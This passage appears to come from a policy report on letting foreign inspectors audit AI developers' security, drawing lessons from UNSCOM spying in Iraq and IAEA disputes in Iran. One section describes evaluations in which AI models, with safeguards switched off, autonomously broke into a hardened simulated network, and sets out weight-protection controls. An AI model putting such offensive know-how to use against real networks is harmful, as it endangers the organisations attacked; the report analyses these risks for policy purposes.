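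These rules are evidence of what experienced regulators fear, but they don't prove that secrecy prevents attacks. Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare for anyone to compare plants that publish their plans with plants that don't. Swire's point about agencies hiding too much also applies to these agencies. The practice does show that confidentiality need not rule out inspection. American nuclear inspectors see almost everything, but they work for the same government that wants the plant protected.

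Arnold wants similar treatment for AI. He would have the government audit the data centres that hold the riskiest models and classify the models and the methods of building them as state secrets. He proposes this despite having written at length about the harm done by excessive government secrecy. If Washington followed his advice, admitting a Chinese inspector would require it to release state secrets to a foreign power, a much harder decision than letting a company share its own documents.

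### Principles, settings, flaws and people

Larkfield could safely reveal most of its design principles, such as encrypting its weights, requiring two people to approve any copy and limiting how fast data can leave. A rival would gain little from knowing these, since any competent thief would assume them.

The settings that put a principle into practice are harder to judge. Revealing that two people must approve is harmless, but the names of the ten people who can approve would show a foreign intelligence service whom to try to recruit. Larkfield can safely say that it limits outgoing data, but not what the limit is. It would have to judge each setting separately, because some are quick to change after a visit and others are built into the whole network.

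Exposing an unfixed flaw is safe only if Larkfield can repair it before anyone uses it. Until then, a complete description gives whoever reads it what they need to exploit the flaw. Exposing an employee's vulnerabilities is riskier still, because a laboratory can change an engineer's password or duties but can't fix the engineer's circumstances. The inspecting state has a legitimate interest in whether Larkfield vets its staff, but much less need to know what the vetting found about a particular person.

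The trouble is that the safest things to show are also the least convincing, because Larkfield can state a good principle without following it.

### What AI developers already publish

Developers already publish a fair amount about their security, but they mostly withhold the details that would be dangerous to reveal. In June 2024 OpenAI outlined how it protects the systems it uses for research and named the Microsoft identity service behind its log-ins. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of its strongest models. These included two-person approval and a limit on how fast data could leave the machines holding the weights, though it did not publish the limit. It also acknowledged that the protections weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders or the states most determined to target it.

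A California law passed in 2025 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they secure the weights of unreleased models. They may redact material to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They must also keep the full version for five years, so the public sees an outline and someone with more authority could demand the rest.

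Other publications about "security" concern misuse by customers, which is easy to confuse with theft. For example, OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can use these figures to judge what criminals might do through OpenAI's service, but not whether someone could steal the model.

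Published material is a good place for a government to start its inventory, because anything a developer has already made public doesn't count as a leak. But a rival's inspectors would learn almost nothing if they saw only that material, and they couldn't verify any of it.

### Whether AI changes the answer

Secrecy protects a network best when attackers find it hard to explore. AI may be making exploration easy. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest simulated network, which it built without deliberately planting a way in. Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

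Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the simulated network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute told the models only to gain administrative control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. This roughly matches one of OpenAI's definitions of "Critical" cyber capability, which is planning and carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

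The conditions favoured the models in ways that matter for Larkfield. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which a thief with stolen weights might also do but an ordinary customer could not. The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. Zorz adds that one important Windows protection was off and that the software lacked recent patches. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Since the goal was administrative control, the models never had to copy a huge file out of the network without triggering an alarm.

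The models also started with more access than the institute had intended, because a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. They had no log-in details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute treated this as an "assumed compromise", as if an attacker already had a foothold. A disloyal employee could provide such a foothold.

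Even so, the result weakens the case for keeping some of the inventory secret. The models had no map or list of flaws from an inspector, yet they worked out a route for less than the price of a night in a good hotel. If a rival's AI can do that to Larkfield, hiding the map protects it less than it used to. The advantage of inside help shrinks most for what an attacker can discover by exploring the network, and much less for staff duties or alarm thresholds. The lack of defenders in the test matters because exploring is easy only if nobody notices it.

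What a rival does learn, it can also use sooner. Suppose a theft depends on four details from an inspector's notes, and each has an 80% chance of still being true three months later. If planning takes three months, the chance that all four still hold is

$$0.8^4 \approx 0.41$$

If AI cuts the planning to one day, and details go out of date at a steady rate independently of each other, the chance is

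$$0.8^{4/90} \approx 0.99$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why regular changes to a network protect it less against a fast attacker. Larkfield would have to change its settings before the notes reached someone who could use them, rather than wait for the notes to go out of date.

With good notes from the inspectors, a rival could also build a copy of the network and have its AI attack the copy hundreds of times, at perhaps $168 a run, without Larkfield knowing. In Swire's terms, this would turn a first attack into a repeated one. The practice would help only as far as the copy resembled the original, so more complete notes would make it more useful.

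Attacks outside the laboratory have so far been less inventive. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AI models had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed log-in details. Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). If that holds for AI developers too, a badly run laboratory is in danger whether or not it admits inspectors, and it should expect attackers to find the ordinary weaknesses in the inspectors' notes anyway.

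Defenders can use AI too. Richard Horne, who heads the centre, said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, 2026). The centre's advice after the Zero Energy result included patching within hours (KBY Technologies, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, 2026). A developer that patched that quickly could leave inspectors with a list of flaws that no longer existed. But Dave Chismon, one of the centre's technology chiefs, thinks attackers can currently use AI more freely than defenders can. An attacker can risk breaking something by mistake, whereas Larkfield's staff have to keep its systems running while they repair them.

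The institute plans to test future models on Zero Energy from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If it also adds defenders, the gap between the two results would give governments a rough measure of how much an attacker with good AI still gains from inside help.

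## When inspectors serve an intelligence service: the UN in Iraq

The best-documented case of a government spying through inspectors comes from Iraq in the 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this, while the International Atomic Energy Agency took the lead on nuclear weapons. UNSCOM got rid of most of what it was looking for. It also gave American intelligence access to Iraq, and by the end of 1998 its inspectors had left for good.

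### A commission that borrowed its experts

UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, expected a short technical job. As he recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Iraq was losing about $30 million a day in oil sales and only had to give up its weapons to regain that income. But inspectors soon found burnt documents at a chemical weapons plant, and in June 1991 Iraqis shot at inspectors who were chasing a convoy of trucks that was leaving a nuclear site.

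UNSCOM needed people who could recognise what Iraq was hiding, and few countries had them. In an earlier interview (Yale-UN Oral History, *Rolf Ekeus*, 1998), Ekéus explained that six or seven countries supplied almost all the biological weapons experts. For each mission, governments lent him specialists who trained in Bahrain, spent a week or two in Iraq and went home. China refused to lend its missile experts. Ekéus sympathised, because specialists who work together every day eventually tell each other how they do things at home.

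Intelligence was even harder to get. When Ekéus first asked governments what they knew about Iraq's weapons, only the United States replied. It also leased him a U-2 spy plane with an American pilot. UNSCOM formally commanded the pilot so that Iraq couldn't hang him as a spy if it shot him down. Other governments helped later, and Time reported in January 1999 that Russia had sent a senior KGB officer.

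Ekéus believed that UNSCOM came to know more about Iraq than any single intelligence agency, because it could combine what governments told it with what its own inspectors saw. This knowledge helped UNSCOM do its job but also made its files worth stealing.

### From inspecting to eavesdropping

In August 1995 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons programmes. The Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard both ran the concealment and protected Saddam. They used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for hidden weapons would also hear Saddam's bodyguards.

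Scott Ritter, an UNSCOM inspector and former US Marine intelligence officer, proposed eavesdropping on the Iraqis. He asked Israeli intelligence for commercial scanners and recorders that inspectors could carry, and Ekéus approved the missions in 1996 (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). The inspectors recorded Iraqis warning weapons sites that a team was on its way and telling them to hide things. UNSCOM couldn't decode the recordings, so it sent them to Israel, Britain and the United States. The results came back too late to catch anyone, but they helped the inspectors understand how the concealment worked.

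Ekéus told Security Council members in early 1997 that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. According to *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), his inspectors had signed contracts promising never to reveal their data to their governments. Ritter told Lynch that if his team found anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". These precautions covered only UNSCOM's copy of the recordings, but analysts in three countries also had them and were not bound by the inspectors' contracts.

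In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the portable scanners with automatic devices that relayed Iraqi communications by satellite to the National Security Agency, its eavesdropping service. American officials and Ritter gave different but compatible reasons for the change. The officials said that UNSCOM's leaders had feared for the lives of any inspectors Iraq caught with scanners. Ritter said Washington had pressed Britain and Israel to pull out because it wanted full control of the results.

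From then on, Washington let only two people at UNSCOM see the intercepts: Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the National Security Agency returned only parts of them. Some UNSCOM officials became so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the agency's headquarters and inspect the raw material. The secrecy also divided the Security Council. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) described tension between the Americans and the Russians, Chinese and French, whose governments had no access to the system.

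### What officials admitted and what others alleged

The story came out in American newspapers in January 1999, about three weeks after the United States and Britain had bombed Iraq. A State Department spokesman said that the United States had never worked with UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". Lippman and Goshko (1999) pointed out in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that this statement did not rule out collecting information to find weapons and then using it for something else. Butler was blunter: "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not."

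American officials then confirmed the eavesdropping to Lippman and Gellman. They said Washington had passed on the intelligence about weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Saddam, though it had proved of little use for that. This is the firmest evidence in the case, because the officials admitted what their government had denied until that week. The officials regarded the extra intelligence as a bonus from legitimate work, but a White House aide told Time that "the whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

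In March, the Washington Post published a more damaging report, citing unnamed officials and classified documents. It said that American technicians had installed a system in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters, and had hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, noted that this operation, unlike the scanners, had nothing to do with finding banned weapons and that UNSCOM had not known about it. Ekéus, Butler and Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, all denied knowing of it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman would not say whether UNSCOM had known, but insisted that everything the United States did was to support it. The Post's report is detailed and probably right, but it depends on anonymous sources.

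Ritter, who had resigned in August 1998, went further. The following February, he alleged that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. In his book, he claimed that CIA paramilitary officers had served on inspection teams. He also claimed that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with one team during a June 1996 coup attempt and might have orchestrated it. CBS News added that he did not prove all his claims.

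Ritter was well placed to know, and officials confirmed much of what he said about the takeover. But he had fallen out with his government, which had cut off his access to the intercepts, partly because of an investigation into whether he had given secrets to Israel. He and Ekéus agreed that UNSCOM itself had run the eavesdropping before 1998. Ritter claimed that Butler then let the Americans take control of it, which Butler denied. The coup allegation is the weakest, because the presence of CIA staff does not show what they were doing.

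The press accounts also contradict each other. Vest and Madsen (1999) pointed out that The New York Times described a single CIA spy setting up one device, while Time described several military intelligence operatives planting bugs. Readers can trust the outline of the story more than these details.

Britain had its own small cell, Operation Rockingham, in the Defence Intelligence Staff, which supported the inspectors and studied what they found. Ritter later accused it of selecting evidence that Iraq still had weapons and ignoring the rest. If he was right, a host also has to worry that a foreign government could use inspectors' notes to build a misleading case for war.

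### Whether inspections guided the bombs

American and British forces began bombing Iraq on 16 December 1998, hours after the inspectors left, and continued for four nights. The operation, called Desert Fox, was officially meant to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and reduce the threat it posed to its neighbours. The defence analyst William Arkin examined the list of 100 targets for The Washington Post and communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He counted only 13 targets connected with chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles, and 49 belonging to the regime, such as palaces and the offices of the secret police.

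Eighteen targets were listed as "WMD security", meaning the headquarters and barracks of the forces UNSCOM had been tracking. The British government counted 30 targets as part of Iraq's weapons programmes, apparently by adding these buildings to the 12 factories and laboratories. In 1991 the bombers had hit only two installations associated with Saddam's protection. According to Arkin, the folders UNSCOM had compiled to inspect particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them.

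Arkin's account would settle the question if confirmed, but his sources were anonymous and he did not publish any of the folders. The overlap between inspected and bombed sites is weaker evidence than it seems, because the inspectors and the bombers were interested in the same organisations, and the United States also had satellites, defectors and other ways to eavesdrop. Lynch found it unclear whether the intercepts had helped to select targets. Officials told Time that the intercepts contained details on possible targets but had helped "only moderately".

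Arkin's account of the missile factories is more convincing. UNSCOM had cameras in all the suspected ones and had catalogued the equipment that Iraq could not replace. General Anthony Zinni, the American commander, insisted on bombing only sites that analysts had identified with high certainty. A site that inspectors had studied was much more likely to pass this test, and planners could find it without the eavesdropping. Inspections therefore probably helped planners choose some of the targets, though nobody has shown that the eavesdropping made much difference.

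The United States lost the inspectors as a result of the bombing. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that American intelligence lost what little direct access it had to the sites. By 2002, according to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence based its conclusion that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons almost entirely on presumption. Before the bombing, however, Washington had eavesdropped for nearly three years while the inspections continued. Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model leaves out this quiet kind of exploitation.

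### Why Iraq obstructed inspectors when it had no weapons

After the 2003 invasion, the United States found that Iraq had no banned weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996. Yet Iraq had kept obstructing inspectors, which helped convince Washington that Iraq was hiding something. The political scientist Gregory Koblentz argues that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect Saddam.

Coe and Vaynman use Koblentz's evidence to support their theory. In recordings that American forces captured, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving the inspectors what they wanted would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved palaces or the Special Security Organization. The fear was reasonable, because the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. In June 1996 Ekéus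 recognised part of the problem and agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns, but the Washington Institute records that the obstruction continued. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and that there would have been no war.

That conclusion goes too far. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that also draws on captured Iraqi records, argues that Iraq stopped cooperating mainly because cooperation never brought an end to sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. He had good reason to expect sanctions to continue either way. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said she disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions if Iraq met its weapons obligations.

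According to the chapter, Saddam did fear for his regime, but the evidence that this fear motivated Iraq is mostly from the later 1990s, especially after 1998. Earlier, Iraq had hidden evidence of old programmes because it expected punishment for admitting to them. The chapter also cites the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who found that Iraqi officials feared angering Saddam by disclosing things, even when they had permission.

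Iraq may also have had things to hide even without weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Saddam had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild his weapons. A government with that aim might conceal documents and equipment long after destroying the weapons.

Koblentz and his critics seem to be explaining different parts of Iraq's behaviour. If Iraq had only despaired of ending sanctions, it would have had little reason to single out palaces and the bodyguards' offices. But UNSCOM was concentrating on those places, so it would have met much of the resistance there whatever Iraq's motive. If Iraq had cared only about Saddam's safety, it would not have needed to stop the nuclear agency's inspections as well in August 1998, or to ban routine monitoring in October.

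The United States mistakenly treated Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as proof of hidden weapons. An inspecting state could make a similar mistake about an AI developer that refuses to open a server room. The developer might be hiding poor security, or it might be protecting a military customer's machines.

### What UNMOVIC changed

In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, Springer reported. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, or UNMOVIC. France, Russia and China abstained, according to the Washington Institute. The Arms Control Association's *Shifting Priorities* reports that Annan nominated Ekéus to lead UNMOVIC, with strong American support, but the Council settled on Hans Blix, a former head of the International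 Atomic Energy Agency.

The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue, whereas governments had paid most of UNSCOM's inspectors. Blix also changed the rules on intelligence so that governments could pass information to UNMOVIC through a single officer but would get nothing in return.

Even after these changes, Iraq kept the inspectors out for almost three years. It let them in only in November 2002, under threat of invasion. UNMOVIC then carried out 731 inspections in less than four months, usually with prompt access, and even visited presidential palaces. No scandal like that of 1999 followed. It is hard to know how much the new rules helped, since the army gathering on Iraq's border also gave it a strong reason to cooperate.

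UNMOVIC's rule against giving governments anything in return may have led them to share less intelligence, although they had withheld information from UNSCOM too. The CIA acknowledged in 2004 that it had not told UNMOVIC about 21 of the 105 sites it most suspected, but it may have been protecting its sources rather than responding to the rule.

As UNMOVIC's inspectors reached Baghdad, Blix said that he could not rule out spies among them and would order any he found to leave, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy. In 2004 he told The Guardian that an American official had shown him photographs that he thought must have come from inside UNMOVIC. An inspector paid by the UN can still secretly work for someone else.

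### Warning signs for a state that hosts inspectors

A host should be wary of inspectorate staff on loan from governments, because they will return to their old employers and may still report to them. Borrowing staff does not prove bad intent. UNSCOM had little choice, and an international body inspecting AI developers might not have much either, because many of the people who know how to defend a network against a state work for companies or intelligence agencies in a few countries. The host should examine technicians as closely as the inspectors who lead the visit, because in Iraq the people who reportedly hid the antennas had come to install and maintain a camera system.

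Equipment from a single government is a stronger warning sign, particularly if the inspectorate's own engineers can't take it apart. Ekéus and Butler could not vouch for a system whose contents they did not know. At an AI developer, the equipment might be a laptop that an inspector wants to connect to the network or a scanning program to run on it. Either could do more harm than an antenna, because it might copy files or leave behind a way for an intruder to get in later. The Americans gained control of the eavesdropping in Iraq when they replaced the portable scanners, so a host that has approved one device should also check any replacement.

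The host also needs to know where the inspectors' data goes. If a developer's access logs leave the country for analysis in another government's national laboratory, the inspectorate can no longer promise what will happen to them, however honest its staff are. The host can gauge this dependence by asking whether the inspectorate could still reach its conclusions if that government stopped helping. By the summer of 1998, UNSCOM could not have made sense of the intercepts without the United States. Inspectors probably depend on a government in the same way if they can't explain how they reached a finding, or if their own colleagues aren't allowed to see the evidence for it.

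Iraq spent years accusing UNSCOM of spying, including years when it was hiding evidence of its weapons programmes, so few governments took the complaint seriously when it turned out to be partly true. A host will be more believable if it objects to a particular device or transfer of data and offers the inspectors another way to get their answer.

These signs matter most when an inspectorate is supposed to be neutral. If the US and China sent inspectors to each other's AI developers, each host would know which government the inspectors worked for and should expect that government's intelligence service to read their notes.

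## When inspection data is blamed for attacks: Iran and the nuclear inspectors

American officials admitted eavesdropping through UNSCOM, but nobody has produced comparable evidence against the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Iran. For more than fifteen years, Iran has accused the agency of helping assassins, saboteurs and bombers. These accusations are now part of Iran's case for keeping inspectors away from nuclear sites that the United States and Israel have bombed.

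The agency's inspections, known as safeguards, check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors measure uranium, seal containers, install cameras and compare buildings with the country's declared plans. In 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, refused an additional agreement that would have given inspectors wider access. He said the agency would "pass our information to America", Dawn reported.

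### The names of scientists

Between January 2010 and January 2012, assassins killed four people linked to Iran's nuclear programme and wounded a fifth. Iran blamed Israel and Western intelligence services. Days after the physicist Majid Shahriari was killed in November 2010, Iran's intelligence minister, Heydar Moslehi, said that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) included spies, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. In October 2011, President Ahmadinejad claimed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists, as quoted in Radio Zamaneh's *Ahmadinejad accuses IAEA of releasing list of Iranian scientists*.

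A month later Iran's envoy to the agency, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, wrote to its head that publishing scientists' names had made them targets. Kreider and Momtaz (2011), in *You've Made Our Nuke Scientists Human Targets, Says Iran*, found that the report he objected to named only one scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. The agency declined to comment on whether it had put anyone at risk. Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, but the UN Security Council had already named him publicly when it sanctioned him in 2007, so Israel had little need for the agency's report to identify him.

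Iran made a more specific charge in January 2012, eight days after a motorcyclist killed Mostafa Ahmadi-Roshan with a magnetic bomb. Eshagh Al Habib, Iran's deputy ambassador to the UN, spoke of a "high suspicion" that the killers had used the UN sanctions list and the agency's interviews with scientists, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran says scientist's killer may have used UN info*. He added that Ahmadi-Roshan had recently met inspectors. The agency's spokeswoman replied, "The Agency has not released this man's name. We do not know him" (Otago Daily Times' *Watchdog rejects Iran accusation over scientist's killing* (2012)).

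Her answer doesn't rule out a leak by an individual inspector. But Ahmadi-Roshan was reportedly a supervisor at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and would probably have met inspectors in that job anyway. He was not on the sanctions list, though Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, the scientist wounded in 2010, was. That is the strongest link between a UN document and an attack, but the list was public and the Security Council had written it.

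Iran arrested 20 people over the deaths of Shahriari and Ahmadi-Roshan. In 2012 Human Rights Watch objected that Iran was trying suspects in secret and denying them access to lawyers, which raised doubts about whether Iran had credible evidence. In June 2025 Iranian state media published papers that Iran claimed to have taken from Israel, and said they proved that the agency had passed on scientists' names. If genuine, the papers would be much better evidence than a meeting with inspectors, but nobody outside Iran seems to have authenticated them.

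### Sabotage at Fordow and Natanz

Abbasi-Davani recovered and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation. In September 2012 he told the agency's annual conference that explosives had cut the power lines to Fordow, an underground enrichment plant, on 17 August. A sudden power cut can break centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines used for enrichment. The next morning, inspectors asked for an unannounced visit. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says saboteurs cut power to nuclear site*, Abbasi-Davani asked who else could get into the plant so quickly to "record and report failures".

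He also accused the agency of giving saboteurs Iran's "honest reports" about the damage from Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck centrifuges at Natanz. Agency officials "fiercely resisted" any suggestion that inspectors had taken part in sabotage, according to a press article that the blog Global Chessboard (2012) reposted.

The timing of the visit is weak evidence, because unannounced inspections were a normal part of the agency's work at enrichment plants. But Abbasi-Davani had noticed a real problem, which is that inspection data can show saboteurs whether an attack worked. A saboteur can easily check that a power line is down, but needs information from inside the plant to know whether the centrifuges survived. The agency counted the centrifuges at Natanz every few months and reported the totals. In 2010 outside analysts used those totals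 to estimate that Stuxnet had knocked out about 1,000 machines. The attackers could have made the same calculation without recruiting an inspector. Abbasi-Davani told the conference that people plotting attacks had learned from the agency's published reports that their attacks had failed.

A hacker inside an AI developer's network would want similar news. If an inspection report praised the developer for finding an intrusion in one part of the network but didn't mention one in another part, the hacker would know which route was still open.

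### Inspectors' equipment

In October 2019 an explosives detector at the gate of Natanz went off as an inspector arrived. Iran's envoy, Kazem Gharibabadi, told the agency's board that the detector had found nitrates, and Iran withdrew the inspector's accreditation. The agency disputed Iran's account and objected that Iran had briefly stopped her from leaving the country.

Iran then began to suspect the agency's cameras. In June 2021 saboteurs attacked a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, damaging some of the cameras there. Iran removed them all, and in December its officials said they were investigating whether the attackers had used them. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, showed a camera at a press conference and called the idea "absurd". He explained that the cameras store their pictures and cannot transmit them from the site. The agency also gave Iranian security officials a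 sample camera to examine before it installed replacements.

In July 2025 an Iranian member of parliament, Mahmoud Nabavian, claimed that Iran had found suspicious chips in inspectors' shoes. He gave no details that an outsider could check, and Iran doesn't seem to have shown anyone the chips.

The accusation about the cameras was easier to investigate because both sides could take a camera apart. It was also reasonable to raise, because American technicians had reportedly hidden antennas in UNSCOM's camera system. But examining a new camera can't prove what was inside one destroyed in an explosion, so a host should inspect equipment before it is installed and keep an identical sample.

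### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In November 2024 the agency's board asked for a full assessment of Iran's past and present nuclear work. The resulting report, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), came out on 31 May. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* (2025), it presented clear evidence that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations but no evidence of a current illicit programme. On 12 June the board declared Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in, bombing Fordow, Natanz and a site at Isfahan.

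On 19 June Esmaeil Baqaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in the war. He argued that Western governments had used the report to obtain the board's decision, and Israel had then used the decision as a pretext. Grossi had told reporters that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. The board's decision gave Israel a useful argument, but it can't have been why Israel began preparing, because Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, six months before the report.

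Baqaei's charge was about the justification for the war, not whether inspectors helped choose targets. Ten days before the attack, Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA (2025) had objected in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* that the agency's report relied on documents from Israel, which the mission accused of sabotage and of assassinating Iranian scientists. When an agency accepts intelligence from one government about another, people are likely to wonder whether it gives anything in return, even if it doesn't.

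The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were among the targets. By then Iran had kept inspectors out of the previously bombed sites for more than eight months, so anything they knew about those sites was out of date. Mohammad Eslami, who now heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, still made his broadest accusation that November. He told the Russian broadcaster RT that Grossi was "one of our enemies" and accused him of "relaying information on to them". *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), a 6 November report by the Cuban state agency Prensa Latina, gives no evidence for the charge. The IAEA did not immediately respond.

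### What inspectors knew that attackers did not

Iran's two best-known enrichment plants became known before any inspector had visited them. An Iranian opposition group exposed Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed Fordow in 2009, after their intelligence services had watched it for years. General Dan Caine, the most senior American military officer, said after the June 2025 strikes that two analysts at a Pentagon agency had studied Fordow for about 15 years. They knew about the ventilation shafts that American bombs were aimed at.

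Inspectors know more about the inside of a plant because the host has to give the agency its design information, but people who work there know it too. Dutch and American journalists reported in 2019 that an engineer recruited by Dutch intelligence had collected information inside Natanz for the Stuxnet operation. The Flame spyware also copied documents from Iranian computers. In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a Tehran warehouse and took tens of thousands of pages of Iran's nuclear records. Much of this archive concerned weapons work up to 2003, so it was a better guide to scientists and old sites than to the layout of a working plant in 2025.

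The most valuable information that only the inspectors had was probably about Iran's uranium, since satellites can photograph a container but not measure what is inside it. The agency put the stock of uranium enriched to 60%, a short step from the 90% used in weapons, at 440.9 kilograms. AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* reported that inspectors last saw the stock on 10 June 2025, three days before Israel attacked. Their notes would have been very useful to an attacker trying to destroy the stock.

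There is no public sign that the attackers did. The stock remained unaccounted for in November 2026, but Iran could have moved it after the inspectors left, and bombs may not have been able to reach it. Another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, offers a better test. Iran declared it to the agency on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network that the attackers had bombed. If they were right, the attackers hit the site of a plant that no inspector had seen.

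None of the known attacks therefore required information that only inspectors had. Inspection data might still have helped attackers confirm what they already suspected from agents or satellite images, and outsiders would probably never find out.

### The agency's secrets and who obtained them

*Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, 2021) quotes the agency's strict confidentiality rules at length and complains that the agency didn't follow them. Staff must not disclose confidential information, even after they leave. The agency may ask Iran only for the minimum it needs, and may share what it learns only with the board and with staff who need it for their work. Iran can have inspectors read particularly sensitive design documents in Iran instead of sending copies to the agency in Vienna. An AI developer could ask for the same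 arrangement for its network map.

Protection is weakest once the agency reports its results. Iran complained that more than 1,000 people, including some who had left their diplomatic posts, could open confidential reports on a website for member states. The reports gave quantities of nuclear material to the gram and details of how facilities were built and run. Iran had been raising the issue since 2005, when it asked the agency to consider "the potential threat of armed attacks". In December 2020, Iran threatened legal action over another leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

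Iran is right that the reports leak. On 13 November 2026 the agency sent its members a confidential report on Iran, and Reuters and the Associated Press both described it the same day. Iran proposed that the agency publish nothing about Iranian nuclear activities without Iran's consent, but that would let a state suppress evidence of its own violations. The governments on the board also need enough detail to judge whether a violation has occurred, and each can pass that detail to its intelligence service.

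Outsiders have also gained access to the agency's communications and computers. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that the United States had intercepted telephone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, and Iranian diplomats. In November 2012 hackers stole the contact details of more than 100 experts from an old agency server and posted them online. The following year the agency found malicious software on some of its computers, but said the infection had not affected inspection data.

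Iran apparently committed the best-documented theft of inspection secrets. The IAEA's May 2025 report concluded that Iran had obtained highly confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). Iran rejected the accusation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that Iranian officials had circulated agency documents between 2004 and 2006 to help them prepare their answers. Those documents were found in the archive Israel seized.

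An AI developer could cheat in the same way. If it knew which servers the inspectors would ask about, it could secure those and neglect the rest. The inspectorate must therefore keep its plans secret from the host as well as protect the host's secrets from everyone else. The theft also makes Iran's charge more plausible, because if Iran could get the agency's files, Israel and the United States presumably could too.

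### Inspecting a site that may be bombed again

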